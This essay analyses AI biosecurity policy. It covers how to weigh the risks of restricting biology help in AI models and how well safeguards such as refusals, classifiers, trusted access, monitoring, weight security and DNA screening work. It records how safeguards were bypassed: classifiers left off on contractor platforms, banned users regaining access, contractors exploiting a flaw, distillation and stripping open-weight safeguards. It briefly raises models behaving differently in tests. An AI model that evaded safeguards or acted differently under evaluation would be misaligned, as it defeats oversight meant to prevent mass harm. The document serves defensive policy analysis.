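Cost-benefit analysis measures the deaths a restriction causes on the same scale as the deaths it prevents. Suppose that blocking advanced biology in a new model would delay treatments that save 20,000 lives a year by six months, causing 10,000 deaths. If the block also prevented an attack that would kill ten million people, it would save at least as many lives as it lost, on average, only if the chance of that attack was at least 1 in 1,000.

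If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the block would cause ten times as many deaths as it prevented, but if it is 1 in 100, the block would prevent ten times as many as it caused. Both estimates are compatible with the evidence, so the calculation can't settle whether the block is worthwhile. But if most researchers kept their access and the delay fell from six months to two weeks, the block would cause about 770 deaths and would be worthwhile at a chance of only 1 in 13,000. Redesigning the restriction could therefore do more to settle the dispute than making more estimates.

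Sometimes a decision doesn't require probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It should go ahead because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds its cost. This method, called breakeven analysis, fails when the possible benefits range from nothing to preventing a catastrophe, as they do for many decisions in this field.

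The benefits of AI are hard to measure too. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed a figure from aviation for how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, using airlines' revenue to estimate the benefit. A similar calculation for AI would leave out most of the value of a scientific discovery, because little of that value reaches the developer as revenue. It would therefore tend to understate the benefits lost through restrictions.

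### Marginal or absolute risk?

A regulator also has to decide whether to measure a new model's marginal risk, which is only the danger the model adds, or its absolute risk, which is the total danger once the model is available. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer the marginal measure where a danger existed before AI, as long as it is measured in added cases, not percentage changes. The same percentage can mean very different numbers of deaths, since a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far more people than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

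The marginal measure makes sense for a single decision. If withholding a model would prevent no attacks, withholding it has drawbacks and no safety benefit. But small risks add up over repeated decisions, as they do when companies compare their models only with competitors'. If 20 releases each added an acceptable 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, together they would add 1 in 500.

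Judging a model only by the risk it adds can also leave nobody responsible. If two companies' models could each give an attacker everything needed, removing just one would not prevent the attack, so each company could truthfully say its model added no risk. Yet the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that also counts the models it expects its competitors to release may behave recklessly because it expects them to be reckless.

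An absolute limit prevents the slow build-up of risk but can fail in other ways. If existing models have already pushed the total risk past it, the limit would forbid every new release, even a model with better safeguards that might draw users away from a dangerous one. It could also penalize a careful company for risk that others created. And it requires an estimate of the total risk, which Anterola and colleagues could not supply for biology.

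A regulator could combine the two by setting a limit for the whole industry, fixing the baseline to a particular year, and dividing the permitted increase among releases. American rocket regulators faced a similar problem when they replaced risk limits of 30 in a million for each of three kinds of launch accident with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI regulators would have a harder time, because an open-weight model stays available and can add to the risk from later releases, whereas one rocket launch doesn't add to the risk of the next.

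### What if the safety argument is wrong?

All these methods can produce a very small number, and the smaller the number, the more it matters whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is correct. The full probability is

*P*(disaster) = *P*(disaster if sound) × *P*(sound) + *P*(disaster if flawed) × *P*(flawed)

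Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe is still unlikely, say one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

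The result depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. If that chance were one in a million, allowing for the flaw would only double the report's figure. But a developer would need a separate reason to believe the chance is that low.

Assuming a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists have made serious mistakes even when the stakes were high. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, put the risk of destroying the Earth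 below two in a billion a year. Two researchers later noticed a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected figure was even lower, so the conclusion held, but the collider had already run for five years by then.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a physicist defending the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure is useful only as a statement about the physics, assuming the physicist understood it.

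The same formula shows why greater possible harm requires stronger evidence. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one expected death from the risk that a safety argument is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

| Deaths in the disaster | Highest acceptable chance that the argument is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Any |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |

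A quick assessment would be enough for the first case, and careful work might be for the second. The third requires more reliability than published science seems to achieve. When the possible harm is that large, an expert's best estimate is not enough by itself, even if it is probably right.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not prohibit everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. No plausible mechanism connects the two, they say, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. AI help with a contagious weapon could lead to disaster through a plausible mechanism, though people disagree about how likely that is.

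### What does this mean for safety cases?

A safety case has to make its main claim more certain than an ordinary argument does. Murray and colleagues note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. The case on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August Risk Report has eight claims. If an argument needed all eight to be true, and each was independently 99 percent certain, the whole would be about 92 percent certain. To reach 99.9 percent overall, each claim could have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being wrong.

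Separate arguments for the same conclusion, by contrast, reduce the chance that it is wrong. Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, so that the second would still hold if the first failed, and the third would hold if both failed. A developer could similarly argue that its model lacks the dangerous ability, and that its safeguards would stop a user even if the model had it. If each argument has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million.

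A shared cause can invalidate that multiplication, as it can for the barriers in a chemical plant. If a model behaved differently in tests, both arguments could fail together, and even a 1 in 2,000 chance of this would make the combined case about 500 times weaker. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence, and that this assumption can rarely be justified. Checking every pair of parameters soon becomes a large job, because five parameters make ten pairs and ten parameters make 45.

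Jackson and colleagues also point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate how likely each one is. They recommend using the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases. For biological weapons, those results will remain rough for some time, so stating what would make a safety case fail would be more honest than attaching a precise probability to its conclusion.

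### Who should have to prove what?

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously. Who carries the burden of proof should depend on which error would do more harm. A criminal court demands strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency room acts on weaker evidence, treating many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is worse.

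The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA officials challenged the warning, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing seven people. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, though the burden of proof should have been on the managers.

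Price anticipates the objection that anyone could then block a technology by inventing a large enough disaster, and answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophes are far from tiny. That is a fair reason to investigate a risk, which takes few resources, but a weaker reason to ban something useful, because a ban can also cause deaths.

A reasonable way to divide the burden of proof would be for critics to first describe a credible way the model could contribute to mass deaths. The developer should then have to show that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards would hold, since it has the model and the test results and profits from the release. It also has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate individual steps, so that none of them can steer the total. Murray and colleagues point out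 that each assessor may picture a different attack, in which case the combined estimate may not describe any of them. Ord and colleagues prefer two teams, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to show that it is real, with several rounds of criticism between them.

How much a developer must prove should also depend on how it releases the model. A company that gives a few vetted users access through its own servers can present an incomplete safety case, because fewer people can use the model and the company can still withdraw it. Before releasing open weights, it needs a complete case, including what happens once someone removes the safeguards.

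## Do the safeguards work, and what do they cost?

The safeguards on the leading closed models make it harder for an unskilled person to get help with a weapon. They do much less against trained scientists backed by a state, and most of them fail once a model's files are public. The burden falls mostly on biologists, because companies have blocked their best models from helping with much of professional biology.

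In August, RAND (2026) published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a plan of nine measures against a large biological attack with AI help. They fall into four groups:

| Purpose | Number of measures | Attackers most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Lone attackers with little skill or money |
| Screen products and customers for materials that could go into a weapon | 1 | Lone attackers and small groups |
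| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Groups able to get around the barriers |
| Deter attacks through early warning, attribution and fast outbreak response | 3 | Well-funded groups and states |

A lone attacker has to get both knowledge and materials from someone else, so cutting off either may end the plot. Suppose model safeguards stop nine in ten lone attackers, and order screening stops nine in ten of the rest. One in 100 then gets past both. If each barrier instead stops 99 in 100, one in 10,000 does. But neither barrier, however strong, affects a state that trains its own models and makes its own materials.

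Deterrence works better on states, because a government has something to lose if others trace an attack back to it, while a cult that expects the end of the world may not care about being identified. RAND therefore wants both kinds of measure. It warns that some will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

### Refusals and classifiers

The first layer is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) reports results for 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous requests, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10 percent. Open-weight models did worse. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this measure, so SecureBio also used 144 harmless prompts, some close to risky topics, that a good model should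 answer.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests stops people who ask openly and give up easily. A persistent person may find a request that works, so companies add classifiers to catch what the training misses. When the classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a dangerous biology request, it passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to an attacker. Someone who triggers the classifier by mistake still gets an answer.

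A company's own testing is limited evidence that a classifier is hard to defeat. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new ways past Anthropic's safeguards than the company's other sources. Anthropic has since reported that its internal method matches the outside participants in its reward programme, but they are easier to match than the institute. If a government team finds flaws that the company's testers miss, a hostile government's team probably could too.

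### Eleven months without classifiers

A classifier also gives no protection when it is switched off. Anthropic first released models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report.

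About 50,000 people had this access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests, so reviewers received no warnings. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors lacked screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers covered by Anthropic's lower threshold.

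Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 deliberate tests. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had either good or bad purposes.

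This is reassuring about what happened, but it is weak evidence about whether the classifiers were needed. If one adult in a million would attempt mass murder with a disease, as in the invented population used earlier, 50,000 randomly chosen people would include an average of 0.05 such attackers, so a clean result was likely with or without classifiers. However, the contractors were not a random sample, and Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have gained this access on purpose. The review could also have missed conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

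In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models contributing to known chemical and biological weapons as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. It has now corrected that rating to low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world danger. It is more concerned that the discovery raises the chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". That concern is reasonable, because gaps in coverage can matter more than a classifier's errors. If a classifier catches 99 percent of the dangerous requests it screens but 5 percent never reach it, about 6 percent get through, compared with the 1 percent that a test of the classifier alone would suggest.

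### What do the restrictions cost biologists?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It knew the broad classifier would frustrate legitimate users. The classifier could move even people with everyday health questions to a weaker model. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic took the danger very seriously, calls the original classifiers "draconian".

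Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it. On 7 August, it announced that the new version had reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Most of the benefit goes to patients, students and doctors, who can now ask about symptoms, test results and clinical work with far fewer interruptions.

Researchers gained much less, because the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

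The remaining restrictions are harder to relax because the same work can be useful or dangerous. Scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a blood pressure drug. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. A classifier can't reliably infer from the question alone how someone intends to use the answer.

Whether the restrictions are justified depends on a risk that nobody can measure well. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates for new weapons made by well-resourced groups. Each group has a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt, each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5 to 20 percent chance of being used within a decade. With ten such groups, these figures multiply to a chance of use between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks some of the inputs are too low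 and objects that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. Even setting that objection aside, the top of the range is 400 times the bottom, which is too wide to show whether a given restriction is justified.

### Trusted access

Companies can make safeguards hinder science less by loosening them for vetted researchers. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. OpenAI provides its most capable relevant models through the Rosalind Biodefense programme, according to a British government announcement published in *The St Kitts Nevis Observer*.

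Specialised biological tools raise the same problem. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the non-profit NTI, proposes a system for managing who can use them. The data used to train these tools may need limits too. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's plan, told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that drug companies already keep much of their data private, so she worries more about open data from universities and research institutes. She supports building large new biological datasets, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use those most open to misuse.

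One fair objection to such limits is that they slow science down. Guerra responded in an interview with RAND that researchers already work under similar rules for human genome data, which protect privacy without preventing legitimate studies. She also thinks safeguards will work only if they leave AI useful for beneficial research. The speed of verification therefore matters. A week's wait for access does little harm, but a scientist who waits six months may have to drop a project or use a less protected model.

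Vetting stops people who have no believable scientific role, but it does not stop insiders. The Army scientist blamed for the anthrax letters, for example, would probably have passed an institutional check. Vetting can also exclude harmless people, including independent researchers, students, and scientists in countries the companies do not serve.

### What has account monitoring found?

A request that looks innocent alone can look suspicious beside 50 others from the same account. Companies therefore search for patterns over time and ban users who break their rules. The best public evidence on how this works in biology comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases.

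All five cases involved working scientists who used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it and obscured what they were doing. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* goes too far when it says researchers used the models to develop such weapons. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* is more accurate because it stresses that the company could not determine their purpose.

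In the first case, a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous or helped scientists develop a vaccine. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts behind it, but the operator regained access within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged most of the help to be clerical.

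The other three cases got past the classifiers because the classifiers don't cover them. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but the people on these projects were experts working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons.

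Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for harm. The company concludes that it needs information about users and their institutions as well as classifiers. It selected the cases itself and has a commercial interest in selling verified access, but the evidence supports its conclusion. In three of the five cases, the users' identity and behaviour were better evidence of danger than any single request.

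Monitoring also reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep records of what they write, and it can lead the company to ban the wrong people. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3 percent of those appealed. This could mean most bans were correct, or that appeals rarely succeed even when a ban was wrong.

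Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published comparable evidence about biological misuse of its models or about long gaps in its own safeguards. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared evidence of this kind of misuse before. The Next Web found no rival that had disclosed anything comparable to the contractor gap. The lack of disclosures doesn't show that the other companies have had fewer problems, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can look more dangerous than one that never searched.

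No law seems to have required Anthropic's response either. The physician Céline Gounder stresses in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that the company acted voluntarily and that there are no legal guardrails against such use.

### Protecting the model files

Refusals, classifiers and bans all depend on the company controlling the model. A thief who copied the model's files could run it without them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic still uses its ASL-3 security standard, which isn't designed to stop nation-states. A government that lacked a frontier model could therefore have a strong reason to steal one, and its experts could make better use of it than a novice would.

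People can also misuse a model without taking its files. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw was open for several weeks, and the company's own monitoring had not detected the problem. For about two of those weeks, the flaw gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. It found no theft of model files or access to customer data.

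A rival developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about biology. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Protecting a model's files, though necessary, therefore does not fully protect its abilities.

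### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model. The commentary *The Open-Weight Problem* estimated that such models were roughly three months behind closed ones on average, and that the gap was narrowing. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* gives about the same figure for the best open-weight model in December 2026. If the gap is similar in biology, refusals and classifiers on a closed model cause a delay of about three months for someone who can run an open one.

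A three-month delay can still help, but only if someone uses it. In that time, companies can learn what a new model can do, and governments can improve screening or prepare for an outbreak. A company that treats its own classifier as a lasting solution will not use the time.

RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that information is only a small step towards an attack, because an attacker would still need materials, a working agent and a way to release it. The tests therefore show that refusals are a weak barrier in open models, but not that these models would enable an attack.

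Open models also have benefits. Researchers can examine and modify them, and organisations can run them without relying on another company. A hospital, for example, could use one without sending patients' records to an outside server. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve could use one legally. A ban on all open models would remove these benefits even for models too weak to help with a weapon.

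Proportionate control would start with better testing. A developer should test an open model in the form an attacker could create, with its safeguards removed and extra training added. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evaluation of 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria for proportional evaluation, and most met none. Developers could therefore improve their testing a good deal without giving up open release.

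Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. The model then never learns the material from that data, whereas refusal training teaches it to withhold things it still knows. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering by removing text about dual-use biology before training. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but scored low on proxy tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Those scores stayed low through up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (pieces of text).

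This is one of the most promising results for open models, because the protection remains in the files that people download. But the models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate virologists, but a developer could release only the filtered model openly and offer them an unfiltered one through trusted access.

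The rules could then become stricter as a model's abilities grow. A developer could freely release a model that stayed well below the lower threshold even after hostile retraining. If a model came near that threshold, the developer could filter the training data and keep the files private for several months while outsiders tested it. The developer would withhold the files of a model that reached the upper threshold, because nobody could recall them once released. One country can't enforce such rules everywhere, and many of the strongest open models come from China. Governments therefore also need protections that work whichever model an attacker uses.

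### DNA-order screening

Many biologists order custom DNA from specialist companies. A careful supplier checks whether an order resembles DNA from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This check works the same way whether the customer got advice from a closed chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it is one of the best available barriers against a lone attacker who has good advice but still needs materials.

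The screening software has weaknesses. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary review, reports that researchers found that it missed some AI-designed proteins. A patch then raised detection to about 97 percent. That is a substantial improvement, but the figure measures detection of test sequences, not the share of real attacks that screening would stop. Screening also does little against a state laboratory that can make its own DNA or already has the organism.

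Gaps in the rules may matter as much as gaps in the screening software, because a better detector doesn't help if a supplier doesn't screen. Gounder argues that the Anthropic cases expose weaknesses in American rules on DNA screening and risky research. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists another check among its priorities, in which suppliers would examine records from AI tools before making the DNA. These records could show how someone had designed the sequence. Companies would need to protect the records, which could reveal a drug developer's trade secrets.

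### Outbreak response and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The last layer limits the harm after everything else has failed. It protects people whether the disease came from a lone attacker, a state, a laboratory accident or nature, and nobody has to know who was responsible or which AI model they used. In the earlier example, where each patient infects two others, ten rounds of infection led to 2,047 cases. If an earlier warning lets doctors stop the spread after seven rounds, there will be only 255 cases, which means seven in eight are prevented.

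RAND also considers fast response a deterrent, because a state gains less from a weapon if its enemy can quickly contain the effects. But outbreak response can't help the first victims, and it does less against a poison that kills within minutes than against a contagious disease. Defending against chemical weapons therefore requires more effort before an attack.

Britain has begun to invest in this layer. In its *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026), the government says a Moderna vaccine factory has opened at Harwell and promises significant investment in a network of national biosecurity centres. In October, it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. The lab will first work on early detection and on faster development of vaccines and treatments. A separate £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical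 countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, half from each, in computing, model credits, access and technical support rather than cash. This could give British scientists tools that the public can't use, such as frontier models with fewer biology restrictions. It also makes the lab dependent on companies whose products contribute to the danger. That conflict of interest would matter more if the lab had to judge whether their models were safe to release, which is closer to the AI Security Institute's role.

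Even a small reduction in pandemic risk would justify the lab's public funding. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the figure is $200 billion, one such event would cost $20 trillion. The British government's £100 million is about $134 million, so the lab would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such pandemic by about 1 in 150,000. Natural pandemics count too, so the investment could be worthwhile even if nobody ever uses AI to make a biological weapon.
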